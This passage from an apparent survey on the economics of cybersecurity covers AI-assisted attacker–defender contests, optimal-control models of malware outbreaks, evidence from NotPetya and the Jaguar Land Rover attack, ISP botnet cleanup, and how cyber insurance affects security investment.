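The shared model also makes the group a more attractive target. If finding a way to exploit the model costs an attacker $1 million and each firm that uses it yields $50,000, the attack is profitable only when more than 20 firms use the model. In Nagaraj and Lee's analysis, the risk that firms cannot diversify away rises with the number of agents when the attacker's prize grows in proportion to that number and the cost of the attack stays fixed.

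Nagaraj and Lee also find displacement between kinds of harm rather than between firms. An attacker with a fixed amount of effort responds to better detection by shifting toward irreversible actions, so prevention is the only measure that works against the worst cases. This conclusion depends partly on the assumption that review cannot intercept an irreversible action, which would not hold for a bank that holds large payments for a day before releasing them. The numbers are illustrative, and they leave open the task of fitting the model to real data.

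Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, studies a contest between one defender and one attacker who both invest in AI. The attacker's AI makes attacks more potent and also makes the defender's AI less effective, for example by finding ways to evade detection. If p is the probability of a breach without AI, h the potency of attacks and D the effective strength of the defender's AI, then

breach probability = ph / (ph + (1 − p)(1 + D))

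Without AI, h is 1 and D is 0. Suppose p is 20 percent and the defender's AI has a strength of 3, which lowers the breach probability to 5.9 percent. If the attacker's AI then doubles the potency of attacks, the probability rises to 11.1 percent. If it also halves the strength of the defence, the probability rises to 16.7 percent. The attacker's AI can weaken the defence only if the defender has invested, so more defence can at first lead the attacker to invest more. With enough defence, attacks stop being worthwhile and the attacker's investment falls again. Bono shows that, if the attacker's AI does not erode the defence too quickly, the contest has at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest.

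In the central result, a defender divides a fixed capacity to process warning signs evenly among points of attack such as e-mail, cloud accounts and laptops. With ten points, the attacker's first unit of AI has ten times the relative advantage it would have against a single point. This extra advantage disappears if a warning at one point helps fully with detection at all the others. If warnings are only a fifth as useful elsewhere, the multiple falls from 10 to about 3.6. Bono takes the usefulness of warnings across systems as given and does not model the cost of improving it.

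Bono argues that when there are many defenders, firms spend too much on private defence, because part of its value is to send the attacker to someone else. They also contribute too little to shared warnings, because each firm receives only a small part of the benefit. This is a conjecture, since Bono did not derive it from a model with several defenders, but the claim about overspending agrees with what Acemoglu and colleagues found for attackers who choose targets.

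Bono also criticises their model for assuming that a firm is as well protected against an infected neighbour as against a direct attack. When attackers compromise a software supplier, its customers may install the malicious code as a routine update, and their defences do not stop it. Their protection is closer to weak than to strong, so investments may not be strategic substitutes. Shared warnings cannot prevent such an infection either, but they can help customers detect what the attackers do next.

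## Prevention and recovery as an outbreak unfolds

Most firms in the previous sections chose their protection once, and each considered only its own losses. A company that runs its own network can change its defences as infections rise and fall, and it bears the losses from every computer it owns. Optimal control is the mathematical problem of choosing actions over time to minimise a total cost.

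In early work on malware, *Optimal Patching in Clustered Malware Epidemics* (2014) showed that if each further unit of patching costs less than the one before, the manager should patch at the maximum rate until a certain time and then stop. The survey *Analysis and Control of Epidemics* (2015) describes similar policies for SIS and SIR networks, with controls that switch at most once. Na and colleagues assume instead that each further unit of effort costs more than the last, so the best policy in their model changes gradually.

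### A controlled SIS model

Na and colleagues start with the SIS model with outside attacks and add two controls. Prevention, η, acts on both kinds of infection, and reactive work, such as removing malware and resetting passwords, adds ρ to the recovery rate. Without random shocks, the infected share i changes at the rate

di/dt = αη(1 − i) + βη²i(1 − i) − (γ + ρ)i

where α is the outside attack rate, β the internal transmission rate and γ the recovery rate without extra effort. Na and colleagues define η as the fraction of nodes under protection. But setting η to 1 gives back the uncontrolled model and setting it to 0 stops all infection, so η behaves as the exposure that remains.

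Their cost function confirms this. In their main example, the cost per period is

0.5 + 5i + (1 − η)²[0.5(1 − i) + 2.5i] + 5iρ²

The terms are the basic cost of running the system, the damage from infected nodes, and the costs of prevention and faster recovery. Prevention costs nothing when η is 1 and most when η is 0, so η is not the protected fraction, because protecting nobody would then cost the most.

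Exposure is squared only in the transmission term because prevention acts on both the sender and the receiver during transmission, but only on the receiver in an outside attack.

This is why halving exposure left 13 percent of nodes infected in the earlier strong-contagion example, while doubling the recovery rate left 39 percent. The square matters much less when contagion is weak. With a transmission rate of 0.05, halving exposure leaves 5 percent infected and doubling the recovery rate leaves 6 percent.

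With both controls, the reproduction number is η²β/(γ + ρ). In the strong-contagion example, the manager can lower it from 3 to 1 by cutting exposure by 42 percent or by tripling the recovery rate.

The squared term suits a measure that covers every node, such as a filter on all traffic, but not complete protection of a fixed half of the nodes, because the malware would keep circulating among the other half. In the same example, 21 percent of all nodes would be infected with half the nodes protected, instead of 13 percent.

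The full model adds random shocks to the transmission rate. In the main example, when half the nodes are infected, the shocks typically move the infected share by 7.5 percentage points in one period. They move it less when the share is near 0 or 1. Oddly for shocks to transmission, their size does not depend on η, so infections can rise by chance even when prevention has stopped all transmission.

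### How the best policy is found

The manager minimises the expected total of all future costs, discounted at 5 percent per period. Let V(i) be the lowest possible total when a share i of the nodes is infected now. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation links the cost of acting now to its effect on this total:

0.05V(i) = minimum over η and ρ of [cost now + expected rate of change of V]

The slope of V measures how much a small rise in the infected share adds to future costs. The steeper the slope, the more the manager should spend now to avoid or remove infections.

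In the main example, suppose there are no shocks, prevention is complete and the manager sets ρ to 1. Each unit of infected share then costs 5 in damage, 2 in extra prevention and 5 in recovery work per period, a total of 12. Infections disappear at a rate of 1.15 per period and discounting adds 0.05, so the price is 12/1.2 = 10. At that price, the last unit of recovery effort saves exactly what it costs, so 1 is the best choice of ρ.

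In general, V has no simple formula and may have kinks where its slope is undefined. Na and colleagues prove that V is nevertheless the only solution of the equation in a weaker sense that allows kinks, called a viscosity solution. They compute it with a policy improvement algorithm, which has three steps:

- Choose any policy, meaning a value of η and ρ for every infected share, and calculate the total cost of following it forever.
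- Use the slope of that cost as the price of an infection, and find the values of η and ρ that are best at that price.
- Repeat with the new policy until the total cost stops changing.

Each round gives a policy at least as good as the one before. The main example needed no more than eight rounds.

### When to prevent and when to repair

The main example is a system under heavy attack, with outside attack and transmission rates of 0.5 each and a recovery rate of 0.15. At these rates, about 86 percent of the nodes would be infected in the steady state without controls or shocks. The table shows the best policy, calculated from the cost function without shocks.

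| Infected share | Exposure left (η) | Added recovery rate (ρ) | Spending on prevention | Spending on recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 42% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 78% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

Na and colleagues likewise find that both controls should be strongest when few nodes are infected. Prevention weakens later because there are fewer healthy nodes to protect and it costs more on infected nodes. They also report that the added recovery rate falls quickly from its maximum as infections rise, whereas in the table it barely falls. The difference may come from their printed rule for ρ, which divides by the infected share even though the cost function does not lead to that division.

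Removing one control at a time shows how far each can replace the other. With both controls, the total discounted cost is between 20 and 30. With prevention alone, the cost is almost the same as with both when few nodes are infected, but it reaches about 55 when nearly all are. With faster recovery alone, it is between 75 and 80 however many nodes are infected. Na and colleagues conclude that prevention can partly replace recovery work but not the reverse.

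This conclusion depends on the cost of complete prevention. In the example, a healthy system can stop all infection for 0.5 per period, a tenth of the damage when every node is infected. Paying this and the basic cost forever accounts for 20 of the 20.6 that Na and colleagues calculate for a system with 10 percent of nodes infected. Gordon and Loeb assumed instead that no finite sum removes all risk. If some attacks always got through, recovery would matter more even in a healthy system.

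The best policy also changes with the other assumptions:

- More outside attacks or faster transmission call for more of both controls, and outside attacks have the larger effect.
- More costly infections also call for more of both. The manager keeps prevention complete up to a higher infected share.
- When recovery work becomes more expensive, the manager does less of it and more prevention.
- Larger random shocks weaken both controls slightly.

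Na and colleagues conclude that managers should give priority to outside attacks because their effect is strong. Part of this effect comes from the squared term. When prevention is almost complete, η is small and η² is far smaller, so nearly all the remaining danger comes from outside. In the table's example, prevention should be complete up to an infected share of 44 percent. Halving the outside attack rate lowers this limit to 23 percent, but changing the transmission rate has no effect on it.

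*Internet malware propagation* (Ghosh and Kumar, 2026) finds nearly the opposite balance between prevention and treatment for internet-connected devices. Its model adds devices that carry dormant malware and devices made temporarily immune by a preventive measure. The manager chooses one constant rate for immunising susceptible devices and another for treating infected ones. The best rates are 1 percent for immunisation and 8 percent for treatment, so 89 percent of the effort goes to treatment.

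Two differences in the set-up help explain this. The outbreak starts from a single infected device and no later attacks come from outside, so treatment can end it permanently. Users also reset their devices on their own, which makes about 10 percent of susceptible devices immune each day, so an immunisation programme adds less. As in the model of Na and colleagues, the costs are illustrative. Choosing the balance between prevention and recovery therefore requires data on the particular system, above all on how often malware enters from outside and how much it costs to keep out.

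Ghosh and Kumar also fitted their model to infection counts from a Windows malware dataset and simulated interventions that began at different times. The number of infections avoided fell exponentially with the delay. The dataset had no information on actual interventions, so this result comes from the model.

### Limiting the peak instead of the total

A discounted total is about the same for a short, severe outbreak as for a long, mild one with the same number of infected days. A company whose repair team can handle only a few machines at once may care more about the peak number of infections, much like a hospital with a fixed number of beds.

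Molina and Rapaport (2022), in *An optimal feedback control that minimizes the epidemic peak*, solved this problem for human epidemics in the SIR model. Their control u is the proportion by which the manager reduces transmission, and the sum of u over time cannot exceed a budget Q. The best policy is to do nothing until infections reach a certain level, hold them there, and stop once enough nodes are immune for the outbreak to shrink by itself. If the outbreak starts from very few infections, the peak is

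peak = (peak without control) / (1 + γQ)

With a transmission rate of 0.3 and a recovery rate of 0.1 per day, 30 percent of nodes are infected at the peak if there is no control. A budget of 20, enough to stop all transmission for 20 days or half of it for 40, lowers the peak to 10 percent. The manager waits until 10 percent of nodes are infected, cuts transmission by about 60 percent, and gradually lifts the restriction over the next 51 days.

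The total number of infections falls much less. About 86 percent of nodes still catch the malware at some point, compared with 94 percent without control. The policy would suit a company with a small repair team, but it would do little for one that loses the same amount on every infected machine. The policy also relies on lasting immunity. In the SIS model, infections would rise again once the restrictions ended.

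*Optimal control for a SIR model with limited hospitalised patients* (2024) studies how to keep as many people as possible from ever catching a disease while infections stay within a fixed cap. The best policy may hold infections at the cap and then add a single period of partial restrictions.

*A Relaxed Control Problem With L^∞ Cost and Jump Dynamics* (Goreac, Li and Wang, 2025) applies the idea of a peak to cyber insurance. In its model, several firms share an external network, and each has a firewall of strength p ≥ 1. Malware spreads inside each firm as in the SIR model and also arrives through the shared network at random times. At each arrival, the average infected share across firms is divided by p, and any firm whose infected share is below the result has its share raised to that level.

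Suppose three firms have 30, 0 and 0 percent of their machines infected, an average of 10 percent. With firewalls of strength 1, the two healthy firms jump to 10 percent when the malware arrives. With strength 2, they jump to 5 percent. The firewall does not help the firm at 30 percent, which has to contain the malware by reducing transmission among its own machines.

Goreac and colleagues minimise the peak of an index of the insurer's reputation, which can depend on infections and on the insurer's capital. The method would limit the outbreak only if the index measured infections. The method also discounts later values heavily, so a late peak counts for little, and it considers the highest value that could occur by chance rather than the average.

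Peaks are hard to handle mathematically, so Goreac and colleagues approximate them with averages of high powers. For example, if the infected share is 10, 10 and 40 percent on three days, the ordinary average is 20 percent. Raising the shares to the tenth power, averaging them and taking the tenth root gives 36 percent, and higher powers give results closer to the peak of 40. They prove that this approach converges but include no numerical results, so they do not show how the best firewalls would differ from those that minimise total cost.

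### One manager instead of many firms

In all these models, a single decision-maker sets every control. Even in the model of Goreac and colleagues, where each firm has its own firewall, a single minimisation determines all the firms' choices. The resulting policies are therefore recommendations for the group rather than predictions of what separate firms would do.

Suppose each node in the strong-contagion example belongs to a different firm, an infection costs a firm $1,000 a day, and the measure that halves exposure costs $200 a day. If every firm buys it, the infected share falls from 68 to 13 percent, and each firm saves about $556 a day in expected losses. If only one firm buys it, that firm halves its own chance of catching the malware, but its neighbours go on spreading it. The firm is then infected 52 percent of the time instead of 68, which saves it $164 a day. Because this is less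 than the $200 the measure costs, no firm buys it, although each would be $356 a day better off if all did.

Cooperation would not last without enforcement either. If all the other firms had the measure, a firm that dropped it would be infected 22 percent of the time instead of 13. Its losses would rise by $98 a day, but it would save the $200 cost. This problem remains when firms can adjust their protection over time, as it did for the users who reacted to the current infection level.

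Assuming a single manager is more realistic for one company's own network, the closed system that Na and colleagues consider. The outside attack rate then includes malware from suppliers and customers, but the model treats that rate as fixed. The cost function also leaves out the damage that the company's infected machines do to others, so the policy that is best for the company would still protect its neighbours too little.

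The manager also needs to know the current infected share, because the right level of both controls depends on it. Malware that hides for weeks, as it did on the contractor's machines before the Target breach, makes that share hard to observe. Na and colleagues leave partial observation for later work. In the table's example, a manager who believes 40 percent of nodes are infected would keep full prevention, while one who knows the true share is 70 percent would leave 42 percent of the exposure in place and spend more on recovery.

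## Evidence on contagion and spillovers

Most of the probabilities and costs in the investment models are illustrative. The models also assume that losses pass from one organisation to another and that one organisation's protection lowers the risk to others. Both assumptions can be tested against data. The evidence for the first is good, although much of it concerns missed deliveries and cancelled orders rather than malware. The evidence for the second is mostly indirect.

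### How NotPetya spread

Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware on 27 June 2017 to cripple Ukrainian organisations. According to *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), it entered through a hacked accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used for tax reporting. It then spread from the Ukrainian subsidiaries of multinational companies to their offices elsewhere. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers.

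NotPetya combined two tools. Eternalblue, which the US National Security Agency had developed and a hacking group had leaked in April 2017, let it move between computers without human help. Mimikatz found administrators' passwords in the memory of infected machines. The WannaCry worm had used Eternalblue about six weeks before NotPetya did. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a UK body that grades cyber events by their cost and reach, cites WannaCry as a case of malware that spread across many organisations.

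These outbreaks show that malware can cross borders and company networks within hours or days, but NotPetya is weaker evidence of contagion between firms than it first appears. Many victims caught it from the same tax software, which is a correlated risk, and it then spread mainly inside each company. The damage inside a company seems to have depended on how closely its systems were connected. Maersk lost $300 million, while the advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, which Crosignani and colleagues attribute partly to its systems not being fully integrated. Comparing two very different companies proves little, but the result fits the network models, in which fewer links mean fewer infections.

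### Losses among customers

NotPetya cost eight listed companies, including Merck, FedEx and Maersk, about $1.8 billion in total. To estimate the losses of these companies' trading partners, Crosignani and colleagues used a database of business relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers. They compared these firms' operating profits before and after the attack with those of similarly sized firms in the same industry and country that had no connection to the eight. They give the example of comparing a medical equipment maker that ships with Maersk to a similar one whose shipping line escaped the malware.

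The customers' annual operating profits fell by 1.3 percent of their assets relative to the comparison firms, about a quarter of what the median firm earned. Crosignani and colleagues conservatively estimate the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times the loss of the eight companies themselves. The suppliers' profits fell by less than half as much, a drop that was not statistically significant. Customers of the customers suffered no measurable loss.

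Poor security among the customers is an unlikely explanation, because a customer's defences had little to do with whether its supplier had an office in Ukraine. The size of the loss is much less certain. The standard error implies a drop in profits of 0.1 to 2.5 percent of assets. If comparison firms won sales that the affected customers lost, the estimate overstates the loss to the economy as a whole. But it also leaves out unlisted companies, government agencies and all firms in Ukraine and Russia. The fourfold ratio compares companies' reported costs with a loss that Crosignani and colleagues inferred statistically.

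The customers lost money because goods and services did not arrive, so a better firewall would not have helped them, but having other suppliers did. Customers with at least five suppliers in the affected company's industry had no drop in profits, and the losses fell on those with one to four. Spare suppliers are a form of self-insurance because they reduce the size of a loss and not its probability. Supply disruption therefore gives customers no reason to free ride on each other's security or to wait for others to invest.

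The losses from NotPetya imply that malware attacks on companies have a large externality. If losses to others were always four times a firm's own, socially optimal spending in the extended Gordon-Loeb model would be at most about 1.8 times the firm's own expected loss. That ratio is probably not typical, because NotPetya was the most damaging cyberattack up to that time. The attacked companies also bore some of the cost of the spillovers, since affected customers became more likely to stop buying from them and find other suppliers. This gives a company some reason to protect its customers.

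### The attack on Jaguar Land Rover

The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) in late August 2025 also hurt its suppliers. JLR stopped its UK production lines for about five weeks. It has nearly a thousand direct suppliers and thousands more further down the chain, and some of them cut pay or laid off staff. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimates that the attack affected more than 5,000 UK organisations and cost them £1.9 billion in total (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion). The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* adds that JLR bears more than half of this, which leaves less than £950 million for everyone else.

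The Centre made the estimate in October 2025, while JLR was still restarting production, and based it on public data and industry experts' views. It put JLR's loss at £108 million per week without production and assumed a steady recovery from 8 October to full output in early January 2026. On those assumptions, the five-week stop cost about £540 million and the slow restart about £690 million, not counting any catch-up production. More than half of JLR's estimated lost output was therefore a forecast. The Centre also assumed that key suppliers would stay solvent, and it excluded losses outside the UK.

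The difference from NotPetya may come from the kind of supplier. A firm that makes parts for one carmaker cannot easily sell them to another, whereas Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers in their study may have kept delivering or found other buyers. Their data also cover mostly large listed firms, so they would not show hardship at small suppliers.

Neither estimate measures the kind of contagion that the epidemic models describe. Gofman (2020), discussing *Pirates without Borders*, distinguishes three channels through which a cyberattack can spread along a supply chain. The affected firm buys and produces less (sales), it gives customers less time to pay and asks suppliers for more time (liquidity), or the attack reaches its trading partners' computer systems (IT). The epidemic models describe the IT channel, but the losses of NotPetya's indirect victims and JLR's suppliers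 came mainly through trade. The Cyber Monitoring Centre also distinguishes the JLR attack from both WannaCry and the CrowdStrike failure, in which faulty software disrupted thousands of firms at once without any infection.

Case studies can follow the IT channel more closely. *Cyberattacks in supply chains* (Zhang, Ba and Li, 2026) traces seven well-known attacks from entry to escalation, in sectors such as retail, logistics and health care. Such studies can show how an intruder got from a supplier to its customer, as at Target. But they start from attacks that succeeded, so they cannot show how often an intrusion at a supplier leads to one at a customer. Most of the results about investment depend on that frequency, which is the transmission probability, q.

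### What internet providers gain from cleaning up

The investment models assume that nobody gets paid for protecting others. In *Economics of Malware*, a study for the OECD, van Eeten and Bauer (2008) examined whether that is true in practice. In 2007 their team held 41 interviews with 57 professionals in six countries, including staff of internet providers, online businesses and software vendors.

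Infected home computers create an externality. Criminals combine them into remotely controlled networks called botnets and use these to send spam or attack websites, often without the owners noticing. An internet provider could disconnect the owners, but a UK parliamentary committee argued in 2007 that providers had no incentive to do so, because disconnected customers would call the help desk.

The providers whom van Eeten and Bauer interviewed did have incentives to improve security. If a provider's customers send too much spam, blacklist operators list its addresses and other networks refuse its e-mail. At one medium-sized provider, spammers set up more than a thousand e-mail accounts, and the resulting blacklisting prompted 30,000 calls from customers whose messages no longer arrived. The provider then spent millions on equipment to monitor its network and blocked the connection that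 infected machines use to send e-mail directly. Another provider had sold virus filtering as an extra, but no more than 10 percent of customers bought it, so the provider included it in the normal price.

Banks that compensate customers for online fraud also bear part of the cost of their customers' weak security, and they can reduce that cost by making online banking safer. Van Eeten and Bauer conclude that such incentives usually push in the right direction but are often too weak. They are weakest for end users, from households to large organisations, whose lax security harms many others. Van Eeten and Bauer add that much malware steals from the owner of the machine, so users often have a reason to protect themselves but do not see it. Better information might solve that part of the problem, but a subsidy would not.

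The interviews can show which incentives exist, but not how strong they are. Providers that take security seriously were probably more willing to talk, and interviewees described their own behaviour. Van Eeten and Bauer checked what they heard against other interviews and public data where they could, but much of the relevant data was confidential.

### Infected machines at 200 providers

In a later study, *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues measured what providers achieved. They used a spam trap, an internet domain that exists only to receive unwanted e-mail. About 138 million internet addresses connected to it between 2005 and 2008. Botnets sent some 80 to 90 percent of all spam at the time, so an address that sent spam probably belonged to an infected machine. The team matched the addresses to 200 providers that together held most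 of the market in 40 countries.

Infections were highly concentrated. The ten providers with the most spam-sending addresses accounted for about 30 percent of the world total, and the top 50 for more than half. Much of this concentration reflects provider size, and larger providers had slightly fewer infections per subscriber than smaller ones. But providers with similar numbers of subscribers often differed a hundredfold in infected machines, and often more than tenfold within the same country. The differences also lasted, as the same 34 providers were among the 50 with the most infected machines in all four years.

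Van Eeten and colleagues infer that providers have considerable freedom in how much they do about infections, because firms under the same laws and similar market conditions performed so differently. They also had reason to think that most providers did little. A large provider with more than four million customers contacted about 1,000 a month about infections. If only 1 percent of its customers had an infected machine, reaching them all would take more than three years, even with no new infections. One provider in the earlier interviews paid €16 for an outgoing call. At that price, calling all 40,000 would cost €640,000, plus the cost of helping them.

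The measurements are imprecise because many machines can share one IP address and one machine can use many addresses over time. The team therefore checked its results against spam volume and daily averages, and the main patterns held. A provider that blocks direct e-mail also looks cleaner even if its customers' machines are still infected. The main model of infections per subscriber included factors such as provider size and national education levels but explained only about 36 percent of the variation. The rest could come from customers' habits or the providers' own efforts.

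The study also does not show whether one provider's clean-up protects another's customers. Showing that would have required tracking infections at other providers after one provider changed its policy. The concentration of infections does make it more practical to influence the worst providers, since 50 companies are easier to reach than thousands. Whether governments should make providers responsible for clean-up is a policy question.

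### An experiment with 1,262 firms

The strongest evidence about firms' behaviour comes from a randomised trial of 1,262 firms in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Macau, which Zhuang, Choi and colleagues report in *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*. They scored each firm on how much spam its network sent and how many phishing websites it hosted, which trick visitors into revealing confidential information. In July, September and November 2017, they e-mailed a randomly chosen half of the firms their scores, their rank among similar firms, and a link to a website where anyone could look up the results. They sent nothing to the other half.

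The e-mails reached 565 of the 631 chosen firms, and about four in ten of those opened at least one. Zhuang and colleagues compared all 565, including those that opened none, with the 565 untreated firms paired with them. The table gives the approximate change in each measure relative to the untreated firms, calculated from the study's estimates. The right-hand column covers only firms that had already sent spam or hosted phishing sites, and the firms paired with them.

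| Measure | All 1,130 firms | Firms with earlier problems |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, Composite Block List | −13%* | −35%* |
| Spam, Passive Spam Block List | 0% | −12% |
| Phishing sites, Anti-Phishing Working Group | +1% | +19% |
| Phishing sites, OpenPhish | −1% | −13% |

*Statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

Among all firms, only one of the four measures improved significantly, and only just. If the e-mails had no effect and the four measures were independent, there would be a 19 percent chance that at least one improved significantly by luck. The 35 percent drop among firms with earlier spam is more convincing, because it is about three times its standard error. The effect also faded, as spam fell significantly after the first and second e-mails but not after the third.

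Zhuang and colleagues suggest that firms cared about spam because it meant their own computers were infected, but cared less about phishing sites, which mainly harm others. Web hosting companies may also have phishing site owners as paying customers. A marginally significant drop in phishing sites among firms that were not internet or hosting providers supports this. But only 5 to 8 percent of firms hosted a phishing site, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

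The e-mails probably caused the drop in spam, because they were sent to randomly chosen firms. The treated firms received both the information and the public ranking, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Less outgoing spam benefits others because some spam carries malware, but Zhuang and colleagues did not measure infections at other firms, so the number prevented is unknown.

### Late and partial patches

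In most of the investment models, protection works as soon as a firm pays for it, but a patch works only after the owner installs it. Interviewees told van Eeten and Bauer that patching critical systems could cost millions. Some companies waited for months and installed several patches together, and others never patched because they thought a patch was more likely than an attacker to disrupt their business. Such a choice may be sensible for the company, but it leaves connected firms exposed for longer.

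Microsoft had released a patch against Eternalblue before NotPetya appeared, and a repair had been available for a month when Code Red took off. According to Crosignani and colleagues, many firms reportedly did not update regularly because they feared updates would interfere with their software. These accounts explain why firms delay, but they do not measure the typical delay or the number of infections it causes.

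The patch also gave only partial protection, because NotPetya could infect an unpatched computer, collect passwords there, and use them to enter patched ones. Suppose that an infected computer has links to ten others and infects each with probability 0.5 if it is unpatched and 0.2 if it is patched. Patching every computer would lower the reproduction number from 5 to 2, so the outbreak would still grow. To stop that growth, the company would also have to restrict administrators' passwords until the probability for patched computers fell below 0.1. An epidemic model that treats patched computers as immune would wrongly predict that patching them all is enough.

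### Telling contagion from shared software

None of these studies measures how much one organisation's protection reduces infections at another, although the investment models depend on this effect. Confidentiality is one obstacle. The Cyber Monitoring Centre noted that fewer technical details than usual had emerged about the JLR attack, and researchers often cannot tell which firm an intruder entered first.

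A deeper difficulty is that firms that do business with each other often use the same software. Suppose that researchers study 1,000 pairs of trading partners and find that 200 of the 2,000 firms have an infection, including both firms in 20 of the pairs. If infections were independent, they would expect about 10 such pairs. Two explanations fit the numbers equally well:

- Attackers infect each firm directly with a probability of 9.4 percent, and an infected firm passes the malware to its partner with a probability of 6.5 percent.
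- Nothing passes between the firms. In half of the pairs, both firms use a flawed program that gives each a 20 percent chance of infection, and the other pairs use a safe one.

If the first explanation is right, a firm that blocks all infections lowers its partner's risk from 10 to 9.4 percent. If the second is right, blocking them does not lower the partner's risk, and the remedy is to repair or replace the program. Infection counts alone cannot show which explanation is right, so a survey that found infections clustered among trading partners would not prove contagion.

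Researchers could distinguish contagion between partners from the effects of a shared software flaw by comparing partners that use different software, or by recording which firm was infected first. The order of infection is less useful if attackers exploit a shared flaw in one firm after another, because that also produces a sequence of infections.

A trial could avoid both problems by varying the share of firms that receive help. For example, researchers could help 80 percent of the firms in some supply chains and 20 percent in others, and compare only the firms that received no help. Fewer infections among unhelped firms in the 80 percent group would indicate a spillover, provided that attackers had not moved elsewhere. The trial in Asia helped one firm in each matched pair, so it did not vary the share in this way. If the help also made the other firms safer, the trial's comparison of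 the two groups would understate the total benefit.

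## How insurance changes the incentive to invest in security

Insurance pays for losses after an attack, but it can also change how much a firm spends to prevent one. In *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy*, Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams (2017) quote US officials who hoped that insurers would improve security by offering better terms to clients that protect themselves. When infections spread between firms, whether this works depends on how well insurers can observe their clients' protection, whether insurers compete, and who pays for the losses one firm causes another.

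### A single insured firm

Firms buy insurance because they are risk-averse, meaning that they would pay more than the average loss to avoid an uncertain one. Bolot and Lelarge start with a firm that has a probability p of losing an amount L. The most it would pay for full cover is

pL + π(p)

Here pL is the fair premium, equal to the expected loss, and π(p) is the risk premium, the most the firm would pay above pL to remove the risk.

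Suppose the loss is $100,000 and protection lowers its probability from 20 to 10 percent. The table gives the amounts for a firm with constant risk aversion, modeled by the standard exponential utility function with a coefficient of 1 per $100,000.

| | Fair premium | Risk premium | Most the firm would pay for cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | $20,000 | $9,500 | $29,500 |
| Protected | $10,000 | $5,900 | $15,900 |

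Without insurance, protection is worth about $13,700 to this firm, the difference between the two amounts in the last column. If the firm is fully insured, protection is worth only the amount by which it lowers the premium.

If every client pays the same premium, protection saves an insured firm nothing, so the firm stops paying for it. This is moral hazard, the tendency of insured parties to take less care because the insurer bears the loss. Zhang and Zhu (2017), in *Attack-Aware Cyber Insurance of Interdependent Computer Networks*, likewise find that fully insured users have no incentive to defend themselves when the insurer can see their losses but not their protection.

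If the insurer can check whether each firm is protected and charges it a fair premium for its own risk, protection saves the firm $10,000. That is still $3,700 less than protection is worth without insurance, because insurance has already removed the uncertainty that protection would otherwise reduce.

Bolot and Lelarge therefore go further with premium discrimination, charging lower premiums to clients who invest in protection. Their insurer takes an amount γ off the fair premium of protected firms and adds γ to that of unprotected ones. Protection is then worth $10,000 + 2γ to an insured firm, so any γ above about $1,840 gives it a stronger incentive to invest than it would have without insurance. But an unprotected firm would drop its cover if γ exceeded its risk premium of $9,500.

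### Discounts that overcome the coordination problem

Suppose two such firms share a link. Each has a 10 percent chance of direct infection if unprotected, and an infected firm has a 50 percent chance of infecting the other. Protection is weak, meaning it blocks only direct infection. To base a firm's premium on that firm's behaviour alone, an insurer has to make an assumption about the neighbour. In Bolot and Lelarge's model, it assumes the worst case, an unprotected neighbour, and charges $5,000 to a protected firm and $14,500 to an unprotected one.

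| Situation | What protection is worth to a firm |
|---|---|
| No insurance, neighbour protected | $15,900 |
| No insurance, neighbour unprotected | $14,000 |
| Compulsory cover at the worst-case premiums | $9,500 |
| The same cover with a γ of $3,200 | $15,900 |

Without insurance, the firms have a coordination problem when security is priced between $14,000 and $15,900. Compulsory cover without the extra discount weakens the incentive to invest, since firms then refuse to pay more than $9,500 for security. An extra discount γ of $3,200 removes the coordination problem, because each firm then invests at any price up to $15,900 whatever it expects the other to do.

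The insurer can afford this discount because neither firm can be infected when both invest, so it collects $1,800 from each and pays no claims. Bolot and Lelarge put the necessary γ at p²qL/2, which is $250 here, but their formula is correct only for risk-neutral firms. With a γ of $250, the risk-averse firms in the example would have less incentive to invest than if they had no insurance.

If cover is voluntary, a protected firm with a protected neighbour has no reason to pay even $1,800 for it. Insurance could then move both firms to the good equilibrium, after which they would stop buying it. Real protection is never perfect, so some demand would remain.

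In a larger network, the insurer does not have to persuade every owner to invest. In Kunreuther and Heal's game with ten computers and a loss of 1,000, suppose protection costs 12 for two owners, 30 for four and 45 for the remaining four. Protection is worth at least 13 to any owner, so the first two invest. This raises its value to the others to 21, which is still less than the 30 it would cost the next four, so investment stops.

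If cover is compulsory at the worst-case premiums and γ is 9, protection is worth 31 to every owner whatever the others do, so the next four invest as well. The last four face a price of 45 and still don't invest. But if the insurer then recalculates the fair premiums for a network with six protected computers, protection is worth 51 to the last four even without the discount, and they invest too. Bolot and Lelarge's argument for insurance as a public good rests on this tipping, in which the discount has to persuade only some firms and the others then invest for their own benefit.

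Another suggestion is that insurers could start a cascade of security investment by persuading the hub of a star network to protect itself. But weak protection is worth almost nothing to a hub with many unprotected neighbours, so the premium discount would have to cover nearly the full price of the protection.

### Why competing insurers may lower security

Both the penalty and the discount are hard to sustain when insurers compete. A rival can offer an unprotected firm a premium without the penalty, and an insurer that charges protected firms less than their expected claims loses money on them. Competition therefore pushes γ, the size of the penalty and discount, toward zero, and in Bolot and Lelarge's model, insurance without γ weakens the incentive to invest. The argument that insurance reduces security investment largely follows from assuming that insurers compete.

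According to Bolot and Lelarge, a 2005 paper by Öğüt, Menon and Raghunathan, one of the earliest on the subject, found that interdependence lowers firms' incentives both to invest in security and to buy insurance. *Cyber Security Risk Management*, a 2011 paper by the same three economists, finds that the effect of insurance depends on whether the insurer can verify a firm's protection. If it can, protection and insurance are complements, so more of one makes a firm want more of the other. If it cannot, they are substitutes. Firms invest too little in both cases, and the remedy is a subsidy on protection when the insurer can verify it and a tax on premiums when it cannot. These results hold whether or not the insurance market is perfectly competitive.

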